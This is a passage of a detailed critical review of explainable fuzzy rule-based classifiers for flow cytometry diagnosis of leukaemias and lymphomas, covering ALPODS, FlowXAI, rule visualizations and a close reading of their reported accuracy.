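In *Generating trustworthy explanations with a language model enriched by fuzzy rule-based systems*, Perez-Ferreiro, Catala and colleagues (2025) worked on heart disease, using a fuzzy system for the reasoning and a language model to put it into words. They found statistically significant differences in hallucinations (statements without a basis in the input) and cautiously interpret this as a sign of good faithfulness. The texts were also significantly shorter without being less accurate, which is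 useful because language models tend to explain too much. Statistical significance means a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a physician would also want to know how many false statements remain.

Casalino, Castellano and colleagues applied the idea to a system that detects epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity. In *Enhancing the Explainability of Neuro-Fuzzy Systems with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model explains fuzzy rules that a program has tuned on data, while medical experts improve the prompts and verify the explanations. In *Exploring the Expressive Power of Large Language Models in Neuro-Fuzzy System Explainability* (2025), they compared language models of different sizes and several kinds of prompt, including ones that assign a persona or ask for fact-checking. Both choices affected the quality of the explanations. They also scored the explanations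 automatically for clarity, coherence and relevance, and concluded that such scores can't capture how good an explanation is.

An invented example shows why a fluent text can be a poor explanation. The rule is "IF CD34 is high AND CD45 is medium, THEN leukaemic", and the language model writes, "The sample contains many immature cells with high CD34, a typical sign of acute leukaemia." The text omits the condition on CD45 and adds a quantity, "many", that isn't in the rule. It also gives the cells' immaturity as a reason, which comes from general medical knowledge and played no part in the calculation. A haematologist might agree with every word and not notice that the text misreports the rule. The added reason creates the same risk as an expert's name, even though no expert has looked at the cells.

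A conventional text generator avoids such additions because it can only fill in sentences that its programmers have prepared. *Générer une explication textuelle à l'ère des LLMs* ("Generating a textual explanation in the era of LLMs") reports first experiments comparing the two approaches for a fuzzy classifier. The earlier version of that system reduced the record of the calculation to a list of the elements that belong in the explanation before it produced sentences. Such a list would also be useful with a language model, since a program could extract the conditions from the finished text and compare them with the list. In the example, the program would find only one of the two conditions, along with two additions, and could reject the text before a physician read it.

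## How are the rules shown to experts?

A haematologist who reads "SS+, CD33+, CD13-" knows what each sign means but may still not recognize the cells. In the preprint on ALPODS, Ultsch and colleagues write that the clinical experts they worked with couldn't tell from the rules alone what kind of cell a rule had selected. They describe this as an experience and don't say how many experts struggled or with how many rules. It is plausible, though, because specialists learn cell types as clouds of points in plots, and a rule with three conditions doesn't restrict the other seven of the ten measurements. Ultsch and colleagues therefore showed the experts a set of scatter plots for each population.

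### Choosing the plots

They call this set a visualization panel, or VisPanel. The experts saw it in Kaluza, the commercial program in which they normally analyse samples, and they could choose the number and layout of the plots as in their routine work. Otherwise the ALPODS program chooses. It has d(d − 1)/2 pairs of measurements to choose from, so the 45 plots for ten measurements would become 435 for thirty. The automatic choice and the drawing work like this:

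1. For each pair of measurements, estimate how densely the events of one class, such as bone marrow, lie in each part of the plot. The program does this with a smoothed histogram, which counts the events in small cells of a grid and evens out the jumps between neighbouring cells.
2. Do the same for the events outside the class.
3. Subtract one density from the other and ignore the sign.
4. Rank the pairs by this difference and keep the top group, using the same ABC analysis that selects the populations.
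5. Draw the relevant events as red dots on top of the others.

As a formula, the third step is

> ProbDiff(X, Y, c) = |SDH(X, Y | c) − SDH(X, Y | not c)|

where X and Y are the two measurements, c is the class and SDH is the smoothed histogram. Ultsch and colleagues call the whole method "differential population visualization", or DIPOLVIS.

The formula gives a value for every point in a plot, but a ranking needs one number per plot. The program could use the largest value or the sum of all values, and the paper doesn't specify which. Suppose marrow exceeds blood by 5 percentage points in one grid cell of the CD34/CD45 plot and falls slightly short in every other cell, by 5 points in total. In the FS/SS plot, it exceeds blood by 2 points in each of 20 cells and falls short by 2 points in each of 20 others. CD34/CD45 ranks higher by the largest value (5 against 2), but FS/SS ranks higher by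 the sum (80 against 10). Using the largest value would favour plots in which a rare population forms a tight cloud.

It is also unclear which events the program compares. The methods section of the journal version describes comparing one class with the other, while the discussion describes comparing a population with the rest of the data. Comparing all marrow events with all blood events would give every population the same plots, whereas comparing each population with the other events would give it its own plots, which would be more useful for naming it.

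### Recognizing Population 1

Ultsch and colleagues demonstrate the panel with Population 1 of the Marburg data, which makes up 43% of events in marrow and 5% in blood on average. Its rule is "SS+, CD33+, CD13-", and its panel has three plots:

| Measurements | Where the red events lie | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and side scatter | High on both, among the myeloid cells and apart from lymphocytes and monocytes | Side scatter only |
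| CD45 | Dim compared with other myeloid cells | None |
| CD13 and CD33 | Weak CD13, strong CD33 | Both |

The high scatter rules out lymphocytes, which are small and have few granules. White blood cells generally gain CD45 as they mature, so a dim signal suggests young cells. Strong CD33 fits the myeloid line, and CD13 is typically weak in the middle stages of granulocyte development. The experts concluded that these were "myeloid progenitor cells". The paper gives "myocytes" as an example, but those are muscle cells, so it probably means myelocytes, which are young granulocytes. The running text also omits the minus sign from the last condition, "CD13", but the weak signal in the plot confirms the sign in the table.

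Forward scatter and CD45 helped the experts identify the cells, although neither is in the rule. The panel adds facts that the rule leaves out. As with the thrombocyte aggregates, the program doesn't check these facts in new patients.

According to the text, the red dots are marrow events drawn over blood events, but according to the caption, they are the events of Population 1. About 90% of the events in Population 1 come from marrow, so if the caption is right, about one red dot in ten comes from a blood sample, and the plot doesn't show which ones.

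The plots also pool the training events of all patients. An average of 43% could mean that all seven marrow samples are close to 43%, or that three are at 86% and four at 11%. The pooled plot could look the same in both cases. A physician needs the individual patient's plots to judge a diagnosis.

FlowXAI explains individual cases. Thrun and colleagues store these explanations in FCS, the standard file format of flow cytometry, so that physicians can inspect the relevant populations interactively instead of relying on a fixed set of plots. Their appendix includes dot plots for three false alarms and three missed cases of hairy cell leukaemia. Users can also upload their own files to an online portal. Philipps-University Marburg's *Welcome to PLAIT* describes the portal as a tool for professionals who already know how to diagnose these lymphomas, and excludes its use in diagnosis.

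Ultsch and colleagues report that DIPOLVIS let the experts understand and name every population they saw. They don't report a comparison with experts who had only the rules or who chose their own plots.

### What scatter plots can hide

Drawing red dots on top makes a rare population visible but hides the events beneath. If 3,000 grey events and 300 red events fall at random in a small region of a plot with room for 100 separate dots, the red dots cover about 95% of the region, although only 9% of its events are red. With 600 red events, they would cover 99.8%. The region looks solid red in both cases, so a physician could easily miss that the red population has doubled. Because the explanation depends on whether a population is "many" or "few", a printed percentage beside the plot would help.

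Colouring the plot by density avoids the problem. Ultsch and colleagues do this in part of their workflow diagram, where blue means few events and red means many, but in another plot of the same diagram the two colours stand for two populations. In the leukaemia example, the second population is described as magenta in the text and blue in the captions. Readers therefore have to check the key for each plot.

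A scatter plot also shows only two measurements, while the rule for thrombocyte aggregates has conditions on five. Suppose that 1% of events belong to a cell type that is "+" on four markers, and that each other event has a 20% chance of being "+" on each marker, independently. In a plot of any two of these markers, 4% of the other events fall into the same corner as the cell type, so the cell type makes up only about a fifth of the events there. Applying all four conditions raises its share to 86%. A haematologist who sees the red cloud among grey dots in every plot might wrongly conclude that the rule is poor, because the plots can't show the combined effect of the conditions. Specialists deal with this by gating in sequence.

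Choosing plots automatically adds another bias, because a plot that separates the classes well may not help anyone identify the cells. For example, one Dresden population mixes hematogones with lymphocytes. If two markers distinguish these cell types but not marrow from blood, the program could leave out the plot that would reveal the mixture. The best of 45 plots can also look convincing by chance. If each plot independently had a 5% chance of showing a striking difference without a real cause, at least one would do so 90% of the time. The real figure would be lower because many of the plots share a measurement. A laboratory could reduce both risks by always including a few standard plots and by redrawing the chosen plots with samples that were not used to choose them.

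### Marking a patient on a curve

The panel identifies a population but doesn't show how well "many" fits the amount found in a particular patient. A display can show this by plotting the membership function and marking the patient's value on it. The sample in the first worked example had 2.72% thrombocyte aggregates, and a vertical line at 2.72% meets the ramp for "many" at a degree of 0.60. A small change in the percentage would change the degree there, but not at 4.5%, where the function is flat.

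Ultsch and colleagues print such a membership curve for "SS+ in bone marrow", though without a patient's value. Beside it they show the density curves they calculated it from, with a black line at the decision limit. Physicians would benefit from seeing the densities as well, because these would explain, for instance, why a very high side scatter can count as "SS+" only to a low degree, which looks like a mistake on the membership curve alone.

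But each curve covers only one measurement. Curves for the percentages of the five Marburg populations would fit on a screen, but the marker rules behind them contain 20 conditions. Separate curves also don't show how the program combines the degrees, even though the choice of t-norm can determine whether the result is blood or marrow.

ExpliClas, an interface described in the 2020 systematic review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, uses both pictures and text to explain individual decisions of rule-based classifiers.

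### Rules with many conditions

Parallel coordinates can show all the conditions of a rule in one picture. In the University of Stuttgart's *Parallel Coordinates*, each measurement has its own axis, set beside the others, and each case is a line that crosses every axis at the case's value. Hall and Berthold (2000) applied this method to fuzzy rules in *Fuzzy Parallel Coordinates*, describing them as cutting a swath through the space of measurements. Earlier displays had shown groups of cases as centre lines or plain shaded areas. Berthold and Hall (2003), in *Visualizing Fuzzy Points in Parallel Coordinates*, instead drew how membership spreads along each axis, so readers could see where rules overlap. *Visualization of Evolving Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* calls the resulting shape a "polygonal tube".

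For the thrombocyte aggregates, the tube would be low on the axes for SS, HLA-DR and CD13, in a middle range on CD117, and above the bottom on CD34. It would fill the full height of the other five axes, because the rule has no conditions on them. If an event satisfies the rule, its line stays inside the tube. Otherwise, the line leaves the tube at the axis of the failed condition, which is hard to see in a panel of scatter plots.

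Parallel coordinates preserve all the information in a single line but can lose some when there are several, although Hall and Berthold write that they show data in two dimensions without losing information. For example, two events with the values (1, 3, 5) and (5, 3, 1) on three markers produce lines that cross at 3 on the middle axis and form an X. Events with the values (1, 3, 1) and (5, 3, 5) produce the same X, because the reader can't tell which line continues where after they meet. Different colours would distinguish two events, but not 100,000. The display suits whole samples better, because the Marburg data would need only 14 lines, with the percentages of the five populations on the axes.

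The order of the axes also matters, because readers mostly compare neighbouring axes, and ten axes in a row put only nine of the 45 pairs next to each other. The tube shows only the rule's separate conditions, so an event can lie far outside a narrow diagonal cloud and still have its line inside the tube.

*Visualization of Evolving Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* deals with rules that a program keeps adjusting as new data arrive. Small changes are hard to see when two tubes are side by side, so the paper's software animates the versions of a rule. This could help a laboratory notice that "CD45-" has gradually shifted upwards since it changed its antibodies.

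### Rules that fire together

A tube for each rule doesn't show how the rules interact. A map can show this by colouring every combination of two measurements according to the class it would receive. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) draws such regions for three fuzzy rules, one per class, each with a condition on a single variable. Describing the same boundaries with ordinary limits takes six rules. The paper acknowledges that an expert may find the fuzzy version confusing, because the rules don't make clear how they interact.

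When the rules use more than two variables, a map can show only two of them, with the others held fixed. The rules in the first worked example use four percentages. With the strongest rule deciding, the minimum as the t-norm and the other two progenitor populations fixed at the sample's values, a sample is classified as "blood" when aggregates exceed 2.35% and progenitor B cells are below 1.15%. If myeloid progenitor cells rise from 24% to 35%, these limits move to 3.42% and 0.66%, so a physician who relied on the first map could misjudge a patient with the higher percentage.

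Fuzzy inference-grams, or Fingrams, leave out the measurements and draw the rules as a network. *Fingrams* (2013) introduces them by analogy with maps of science and aims them at a neglected problem: a rule base can be readable rule by rule and still be hard to understand as a whole. Pancho, Alonso and colleagues (2013), in *Interpretability analysis of fuzzy association rules supported by fingrams*, describe four steps:

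1. Run a set of cases through the rules and calculate, for each pair of rules, how strongly the same cases fire both.
2. Remove the less important links with an algorithm called Pathfinder, because the full network is usually too dense to read.
3. Let a layout program place the rules on the page.
4. Inspect the network, or filter it to look at a few rules.

Each rule appears as a circle. In the version for classifiers, the circle's size shows how many cases the rule covers, its colour shows the class, and the number of borders around it shows the number of conditions. Two linked circles may be redundant rules if they share a colour, and are rival rules if their colours differ, like the blood and marrow rules in the worked example.

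Pancho and colleagues adapt the method to association rules, which describe things that tend to occur together. They measure the link from rule i to rule j as

> mᵢⱼ = 1 − Σ |FDᵢ(x) − FDⱼ(x)| / Σ FDᵢ(x)

where FD is the firing strength and the sums run over the cases x that fire rule i. Suppose rule A fires at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 on three samples. Rule B fires at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 on the same samples and at 0.4 on a fourth. The link from A to B is 1 − 0.4/2.0 = 0.8, and the link from B to A is 1 − 0.8/2.0 = 0.6. The difference suggests that A is a special case of B. The formula behaves oddly when one rule is much easier to satisfy, however. If A fires at 0.1 and B at 0.9 on the only sample that fires A, the link from A to B is −7, even though B covers that sample very well.

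In their example, 28 people judged how feminine 23 chair models looked, and a program turned the women's answers into 31 rules. The Fingram split into two groups, one for high femininity and one for low. After filtering, two of the remaining rules had a link of 1.0. They differed only in whether the distance between the chair's legs was "Very Low" or "Low", and Pancho and colleagues concluded that this condition made no difference to how strongly the rules fired. The Fingram doesn't show why, but the two labels may fit these chairs equally well, or, if the program uses the minimum of the two conditions, the other condition may always be the weaker one.

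A missing link can also mislead. Suppose the link between rules A and B has a strength of 0.9, B and C 0.8, and A and C 0.7. In its usual form, Pathfinder removes the link between A and C because both links on the route through B are stronger. A reader could then think that A and C never fire together. The circles are also labelled with rule numbers and statistics instead of conditions, so the reader has to look up the conditions in a separate list.

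Fingrams summarize a whole dataset, but *Enhancing Fingrams to deal with precise fuzzy systems* adds one view of everything involved in the inference for a single case and another of the cases that no rule covers. A 2019 review, *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, noted that nobody had yet evaluated the usefulness of the association-rule version with users.

ALPODS has so few rules that a physician hardly needs a network to keep track of them. A Fingram of its marker rules could still show whether one event can belong to two populations, which is unclear from the publications. Any link between "subcellular events" and "thrombocyte aggregates" would mean that an event can belong to both.

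### Image patches as examples of a label

A rule about an image needs a different kind of display, because its conditions refer to unnamed features. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* divides each picture from the digestive tract into 196 patches and compares each patch with prototypes of normal and abnormal tissue. It displays each prototype as the most similar real patch from the training images, next to the curves for "Low", "Med" and "High" similarity. In one example, a patch has high similarity to the abnormal prototype p6 and low similarity to the normal prototype p1, so the rule classifies it as abnormal. The display shows the margin between the two classes, 0.47, beside the rule.

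A gastroenterologist can see at once what kind of tissue p6 stands for, but not which property of the patch matters, such as its colour, its texture or a reflection from the lamp. One patch also doesn't show how varied its group is. In the classification tasks, training treats every patch from an abnormal image as abnormal, even if it shows healthy tissue next to the lesion, so an "abnormal" example may look normal.

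The label "High" can also mislead. To compute a patch's similarity to a prototype, the program divides the distance between them by the sum of the patch's distances to all the prototypes, then subtracts the result from 1. If a patch has a distance of 2 from p6 and 4 from each of five other prototypes, its similarity to p6 before rescaling is 1 − 2/22 = 0.91. A patch ten times as far from every prototype, with distances of 20 and 40, also gets 0.91. An object unlike anything in the training images could therefore have "High" similarity to p6, and the physician would see a picture of a polyp beside something that doesn't resemble it.

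### Showing how far to trust a rule

If the rules are surrogates, a physician also needs to know how well they match the model. *RuleMatrix* (2018) prints a fidelity score from 0 to 100 beside each rule, inside an arc coloured green, yellow or red. The score covers only the cases that satisfy the rule, so a rule that matches the model on 45 of its 50 cases gets 90. A separate graphic shows the model's own errors on the same cases, so the user can tell whether a rule misrepresents the model or correctly represents a model that is wrong.

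## How accurately do the rule systems diagnose patients?

In its first tests, ALPODS classified about 97% of blood and marrow samples correctly, but the tests were small and probably too easy. The study of its successor, FlowXAI, used 19,493 blood samples. FlowXAI distinguished lymphoma from normal blood with 94% accuracy and recognized chronic lymphocytic leukaemia and hairy cell leukaemia in more than 90% of cases. It missed most cases of three other lymphomas and often labelled those wrong answers "confident".

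### The first ALPODS tests

Ultsch and colleagues tested ALPODS and several other methods on the blood and marrow samples from Marburg and Dresden and the samples of leukaemic and healthy marrow. One of the other methods, FAUST, looks for markers whose values fall into separate groups, without using the diagnosis, and labels each resulting population with plus and minus signs. A random forest then classified the samples by the sizes of these populations. XGBoost is another large collection of decision trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. CART is a single decision tree.

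| Method | Marburg (7 + 7 samples) | Dresden (22 + 22) | Leukaemia (25 + 25) | Size of the explanation for Marburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPODS | 96.9% | 96.8% | 98% | 3 populations, 5 conditions each |
| FAUST with random forest | 92% | 96% | 98% | 79 populations, 8 conditions each |
| XGBoost with LIME | 80.8% | 80.8% | Not finished | 2 populations, 80 conditions each |
| Random forest with LIME | 80.0% | Not finished | Not finished | 21 populations, 2 conditions each |
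| FlowType | 71.6% | 70% | Not finished | 2,744 populations, 10 conditions each |
| CART | 50% | 46% | 90% | 6 rules |

ALPODS clearly gives the shortest usable explanations, but its lead in accuracy over FAUST is tiny. With 14 samples, 92% means 13 correct answers and an average of 96.9% means 13 in some rounds and 14 in others, a difference of about half a sample. A score of 13 out of 14 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between 66% and nearly 100%. For the leukaemia data, FAUST's accuracy is 98% in the paper's table but 92% in the text.

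The tests were probably also too easy. The training table contained events from every sample, and ALPODS classified those same samples. Ultsch and colleagues mention up to 50 rounds of cross-validation (repeated tests on data held back from training), but they describe holding back whole samples only for the random forest used with FAUST. If ALPODS was trained on events from each patient, the results don't show how accurately it would diagnose a new patient.

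A time limit also handicapped the slower methods. Ultsch and colleagues stopped every method after 72 hours because physicians typically diagnose patients within 24 to 48 hours. ALPODS needed one minute. FlowType and the random forest with LIME didn't finish on a computer with 32 processor cores, so the researchers rented a machine with 875 gigabytes of memory and gave these two methods only a fifth of the training events. Even then, the two methods completed only two or three rounds on the Marburg data, and FlowType's 70% for Dresden comes from a single round. A laboratory trains such a program once, though, before any patient is waiting for a result. ALPODS is convenient to train, but the time limit makes the low scores of the slower methods hard to interpret.

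In the leukaemia test, ALPODS reached 98% accuracy using one population, the blast cells. Ultsch and colleagues report in the preprint that adding a second population raised this to 100%, a difference of one sample out of 50. A high share of blasts defines leukaemia, so a program that counts them is close to applying the definition. This is reassuring about the rule, but it also makes the task fairly easy.

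ALPODS has since been put to a more practical use, estimating how much blood has diluted a marrow sample. Its makers trained and validated it for this on 126 marrow and 23 blood samples from 35 patients. Its estimates correlated strongly with those from an established formula that requires a separate cell count.

### Predicting the course of a leukaemia

Hoffmann, Eminovic and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of Clinical Outcomes with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used ALPODS to predict which patients already diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL), a slow cancer of the B cells, would do badly. They had blood measurements from 157 patients, of whom 42 had died or had a first treatment fail and 115 had not.

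ALPODS found 17 relevant populations, which together reached an area under the curve of 0.95. The standard prognostic index, which requires genetic tests, reached 0.78. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a bad outcome gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient with a good one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

The 0.95 is probably too high. The formula that combined the 17 populations was fitted to only 42 bad outcomes, or about 2.5 per population, and statisticians often recommend at least ten. Physicians had also followed the patients who did badly for a median of 71 months, compared with 24 months for the others, so some of the "good" outcomes may just be recent cases. And 80 of the 115 patients in the good group had never been treated, so treatment could not have failed for them.

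The most useful single population was the CD4+ T cells, which any laboratory can count by hand. They made up 4.9% of events in patients who did badly and 13.5% in the others, and by themselves they predicted the outcome as well as the index did. Adding them to the index raised its area under the curve from 0.78 to 0.83. This gain is more believable than the jump to 0.95 because it involves two predictors instead of 17. Hoffmann and colleagues connect the T-cell result with earlier findings about T cells in this disease. But the figures are shares of all measured events, so a low share of CD4+ T cells could partly reflect an increase in leukaemia cells.

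### How FlowXAI reaches a diagnosis

FlowXAI classifies blood samples from patients with a suspected B-cell lymphoma in stages, starting with a quality check called Tile Mining. For each pair of measurements, the program divides the scatter plot into nine rectangles and records the share of events in each. A tube with 11 measurements has 55 pairs, so it has 495 rectangles. The program compares each share with the usual value for that rectangle and averages the deviations into a "strangeness" score. If the score is unusually high or low in any of a patient's tubes, the whole sample counts as atypical.

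The program flagged about 19% of the Munich samples described below as atypical. Experts inspected 100 of these and found that 96 had technical or biological problems that would have made a diagnosis unreliable. They checked only flagged samples, so the result doesn't show how many bad samples the program missed. It could miss some because the deviations keep their signs in the published formula, so a rectangle with too many events can cancel out one with too few.

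FlowXAI doesn't reject atypical samples. It can leave them out of training, and it recommends that an expert review them.

A committee of ALPODS modules comes next, each trained on one tube and one question. In the supplement to the paper's preprint, Thrun and colleagues describe six modules for the question "normal or lymphoma?". Each of three tubes has two modules, one using the more frequent cell populations and the other the rarer ones. Further modules test for CLL and similar conditions, for hairy cell leukaemia and for other lymphomas. An ordinary decision tree combines the outputs of all the modules into the final diagnosis.

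The program also grades each diagnosis by how far the modules agree. It expresses their weighted opinion as a number between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1:

- **Confident:** exactly 0 or exactly 1.
- **Probable:** up to 0.2, or 0.8 and above.
- **Challenging:** anything in between.

The diagnoses form a hierarchy. Level 1 separates normal samples from lymphomas. Level 2 divides the lymphomas into CLL-like conditions, hairy cell leukaemia and all others. Level 3 divides the others into mantle cell, follicular, marginal zone and lymphoplasmacytic lymphoma. FlowXAI doesn't distinguish between rarer lymphomas.

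### The Matthews correlation coefficient

These classes differ greatly in size. In the Munich data, 54.7% of samples are normal and 1.0% are hairy cell leukaemia, so a program could ignore the rare diseases and still have a high accuracy. Thrun and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for levels 2 and 3. For any number of classes, it is

> MCC = (N·C − Σ pₖtₖ) / √((N² − Σ pₖ²)(N² − Σ tₖ²))

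where N is the number of samples, C the number of correct answers, pₖ how often the program answers with class k, and tₖ how many samples really belong to it. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one whose answers have no connection with the truth scores 0.

Suppose that 10 of 100 samples are lymphomas. A program that labels every sample normal has an accuracy of 90%, but its MCC is 0 by convention. A program that finds five of the lymphomas and mislabels one normal sample as lymphoma has an accuracy of 94%, but its MCC is only 0.62, which better reflects the five missed lymphomas. Thrun and colleagues multiply the MCC by 100, and the figures below use the same scale.

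### Results on 19,493 samples

The main dataset comes from the Munich Leukemia Laboratory. Thrun and colleagues split it at random 100 times, each time training on 80% of the samples and testing on the other 3,899. Without any screening of the training data, the average results were:

| Level | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal or lymphoma? | Accuracy 94.2% |
| 2 | CLL-like, hairy cell, other or normal? | MCC 85.4 |
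| 3 | Which subtype? | MCC 81.8 |

Leaving atypical samples out of the training data improved the results modestly.

Diagnoses with more confident grades were more accurate. At level 3, the typical MCC was 90 for confident diagnoses, 77 for probable ones and 60 for challenging ones. On average over the 100 splits, about 59% of the test samples were graded confident, 31% probable and 10% challenging, but the confident share ranged from 52% to 73% in nine splits out of ten. Overall, 94.3% of confident diagnoses were correct, so a physician who relied on them would be wrong about once in 18 cases.

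Those errors are unevenly spread. The supplement to the preprint contains averaged tables of diagnoses against predictions, from which one can work out how often FlowXAI recognized each disease:

| True diagnosis | Correct when confident | Correct when probable | Correct when challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99% | 97% | 82% |
| CLL-like | 96% | 90% | 86% |
| Hairy cell leukaemia | 100% | 96% | Too few cases |
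| Marginal zone lymphoma | 55% | 51% | 56% |
| Mantle cell lymphoma | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Lymphoplasmacytic lymphoma | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Follicular lymphoma | 17% | 19% | 22% |

The published figures are rounded, so the percentages for the rarest diseases could be off by up to about ten points, but the pattern is still clear. For the last four diseases, a confident grade doesn't make the diagnosis more likely to be right, and for lymphoplasmacytic lymphoma it seems to make the diagnosis less likely to be right.

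The way the program calculates the grade may explain this. According to the supplement, the grade is based on a number from the six modules that distinguish normal from lymphoma. "Confident" would then mean that the modules agree on whether the patient has a lymphoma, even if the program has no good basis for choosing which one. The journal version describes the grade as agreement "across diagnostic levels", but its cut-offs treat both 0 and 1 as certain, which suits a question with two answers.

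Some of FlowXAI's confident diagnoses are wrong about whether the patient has lymphoma. Among normal samples with a confident grade, it diagnosed lymphoma in only about 0.5%. Such false alarms can have serious consequences for a patient. Nearly 5% of the samples it confidently classified as normal came from patients with lymphoma. Among the confident cases, it classified roughly half of the follicular lymphomas as normal.

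The MCC reflects little of this. With confident and probable cases combined, the formula gives 85.0 for the averaged table, which agrees with the reported 85.1. If FlowXAI had misdiagnosed every mantle cell, follicular and lymphoplasmacytic case in that table, while assigning each label as often as it actually did, the score would have dropped only to 83. Unequal class sizes distort the MCC less than they distort accuracy, but normal and CLL-like samples still dominate it. Thrun and colleagues conclude that the three diseases need expert review.

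### Is FlowXAI better than a neural network?

Thrun and colleagues compare FlowXAI with a neural network that other researchers had trained on data from the same laboratory. University of Bonn's *Automated classification of B-cell neoplasms with AI* describes how that network works. The program first arranges a sample's events on a self-organizing map, a grid on which similar events lie close together. An image-recognition network then processes the map as a picture.

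The network scored 83 at level 3, and FlowXAI scored 81.8 on all its test samples. The abstract fairly calls the two systems comparable. It also reports that FlowXAI did better when it was confident, but that compares FlowXAI's easier cases with all of the network's. FlowXAI's score of 85.1 excludes the challenging samples, a tenth of the total, and its score of 90 also excludes the probable ones, for about 40% excluded in all. Networks of this type normally produce a score for each class, so the network's least certain answers could be excluded too, which would probably raise its MCC.

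The difference between 81.8 and 83 doesn't prove that the network is better, either. Its makers tested it on a single split, with 2,348 test samples. FlowXAI's score varied by about 0.7 between splits, and would probably vary by about 0.9 with a test set as small as the network's. The test sets also differed, since the network's training and test samples add up to 20,622, more than the whole dataset used for FlowXAI.

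Thrun and colleagues also compared FlowXAI with simpler methods. A random forest that used only the first tube, with each sample summarized by how many events fell into each of many small regions, had an MCC of 79, within three points of FlowXAI's result with three tubes. The forest scored 72 with the second tube and 71 with the third, and a form of logistic regression did about equally well. They compare these scores with FlowXAI's scores for each grade, which reach 88, 86 and 81 for the confident cases. Giving the random forest all three tubes and comparing the results for all samples would have been more informative.

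At level 1, FlowXAI had a higher median accuracy than CITRUS, a program that groups cells into clusters and looks for clusters whose frequency differs between classes. Both used only the first tube. *KI-Modell soll Blutkrebs-Diagnostik deutlich erleichtern* ("AI model should make blood cancer diagnosis much easier") describes a newer open-source model from Freiburg and the Weizmann Institute that finds cancer cells automatically to reduce manual work. Thrun and colleagues have not compared FlowXAI with this model.

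The evidence suggests that physicians lose little accuracy by choosing a system whose marker rules they can inspect, at least with this laboratory's data. It doesn't show that the rules are more accurate than a neural network.

### Small training sets and a second laboratory

FlowXAI is most distinctive for its small training set of 512 samples, half of them normal, compared with 18,274 for the neural network. Thrun and colleagues chose the 512 from the typical samples, with 32 for each type of lymphoma. In a separate test on 638 samples from Marburg, they trained new modules on 200 samples at a time and asked only the level 1 question.

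| Grade | 512 Munich training samples: share of cases | MCC at level 3 | 200 Marburg training samples: share of cases | Accuracy at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 49% | 87 | 57% | 99% |
| Probable | 30% | 62 | 31% | 89% |
| Challenging | 21% | 23 | 12% | 69% |

With 512 training samples, the confident score of 87 is again higher than the network's 83 but covers only about half of the cases. These are all typical samples, because the results for atypical ones appear separately. The other half scored 62 and 23, so the overall score must be well below 87. Still, a laboratory with a few hundred samples could get good answers for half of its typical patients and a warning about many of the rest, which is useful.

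Overall accuracy for typical Marburg samples was about 92%. It was nearly as high for atypical samples, at 98% for confident cases and 90% for probable ones. This seems to conflict with the experts' view that most atypical Munich samples were unfit for diagnosis, although the two laboratories' atypical samples may have different faults.

The Marburg test shows that the method works in a second laboratory, but not that rules learned in Munich would work there, because the Marburg modules learned from Marburg patients. Many of the Munich rules couldn't be used in Marburg anyway. Some have a condition on CD22, for example, which Marburg doesn't measure. Testing whether the rules themselves transfer would require running an unchanged model in another laboratory that uses the same antibodies, which Thrun and colleagues call an important next step. All the data so far are also retrospective, meaning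 that the physicians had already made their diagnoses.

The screening step raises a smaller doubt because Thrun and colleagues applied Tile Mining to the full dataset before splitting it, so the test samples affected what counted as typical. They acknowledge that recalculating Tile Mining within each training set would have been stricter. The effect is probably small, because Tile Mining doesn't use the diagnoses and removes samples only from training. The scores of 94.2%, 85.4 and 81.8 are unaffected because they come from the version without screening.

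### A map of the lymphomas

Rarity is not the main reason FlowXAI does so badly with some lymphomas. Hairy cell leukaemia is the rarest disease at levels 2 and 3, with 202 samples, yet FlowXAI recognizes nearly all of them. The differences between diseases also remained when each had the same 32 training samples.

Thrun and colleagues looked for the reason with a topographic map. An algorithm called the Databionic swarm represents each sample as a point on a plane and moves the points until similar samples lie close together. The program then adds valleys and mountain ranges. Samples in the same valley are similar, while those separated by a mountain range differ strongly. The diagnoses do not affect where the points lie and are used only to colour them afterwards.

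The first map, of about 9,000 samples, had one valley for normal blood and another for lymphoma. Only three normal samples lay in the lymphoma valley, but 229 lymphoma samples lay in the normal one, including 62 of the 186 follicular lymphomas. Follicular lymphoma grows mainly in the lymph nodes, so a blood sample may contain few or none of its cells. That would explain why FlowXAI so often classifies such samples as normal.

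The second map left out normal and atypical samples and had three valleys. One held nearly all the CLL cases and most of the related conditions. Another held 82 of the 146 hairy cell leukaemias. The third held 98% of the follicular lymphomas, 96% of the lymphoplasmacytic lymphomas and 94% of the marginal zone lymphomas, and no mountains separated these three types.

The map can suggest that two diseases are inseparable, but it can't prove it. The other 64 hairy cell leukaemias also lay in the mixed valley, yet FlowXAI identifies this disease well, because a rule can pick out a small cell population that hardly affects the overall similarity of two samples. The map is also less independent of the diagnoses than it looks. According to the supplement, it was built from the populations that ALPODS had selected, and ALPODS uses the diagnoses to select them. This should have made the diseases easier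 to separate, so the fact that three of them stayed together is stronger evidence that they are similar.

If two diseases produce the same marker values, no classifier can separate them. Suppose 60% of the patients with a certain combination of values have marginal zone lymphoma and 40% have lymphoplasmacytic lymphoma. The best classifier would assign all of these patients to marginal zone lymphoma and be wrong 40% of the time. Even a rule that described their cells perfectly, in words every haematologist accepts, would have the same error rate.

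Physicians face the same limit, so they use tissue samples, genetic tests and the look of the cells under a microscope to tell these lymphomas apart. Mantle cell lymphoma, for instance, usually involves a rearrangement of two chromosomes that none of the antibodies detects. Extra markers can help with some diseases, and the Marburg tubes already include two, CD43 and CD200, that make CLL easier to recognize.

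## Do rules taken from a classifier state how it decides?

The main argument for intrinsic rules is that they make the classification themselves, so there is no second model whose output could differ from theirs. This argument holds for anyone who has the full calculation. But a haematologist reads "many (thrombocyte aggregates) and few (progenitor B cells)", a summary that may leave out something that decided the case.

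### The argument for intrinsic rules

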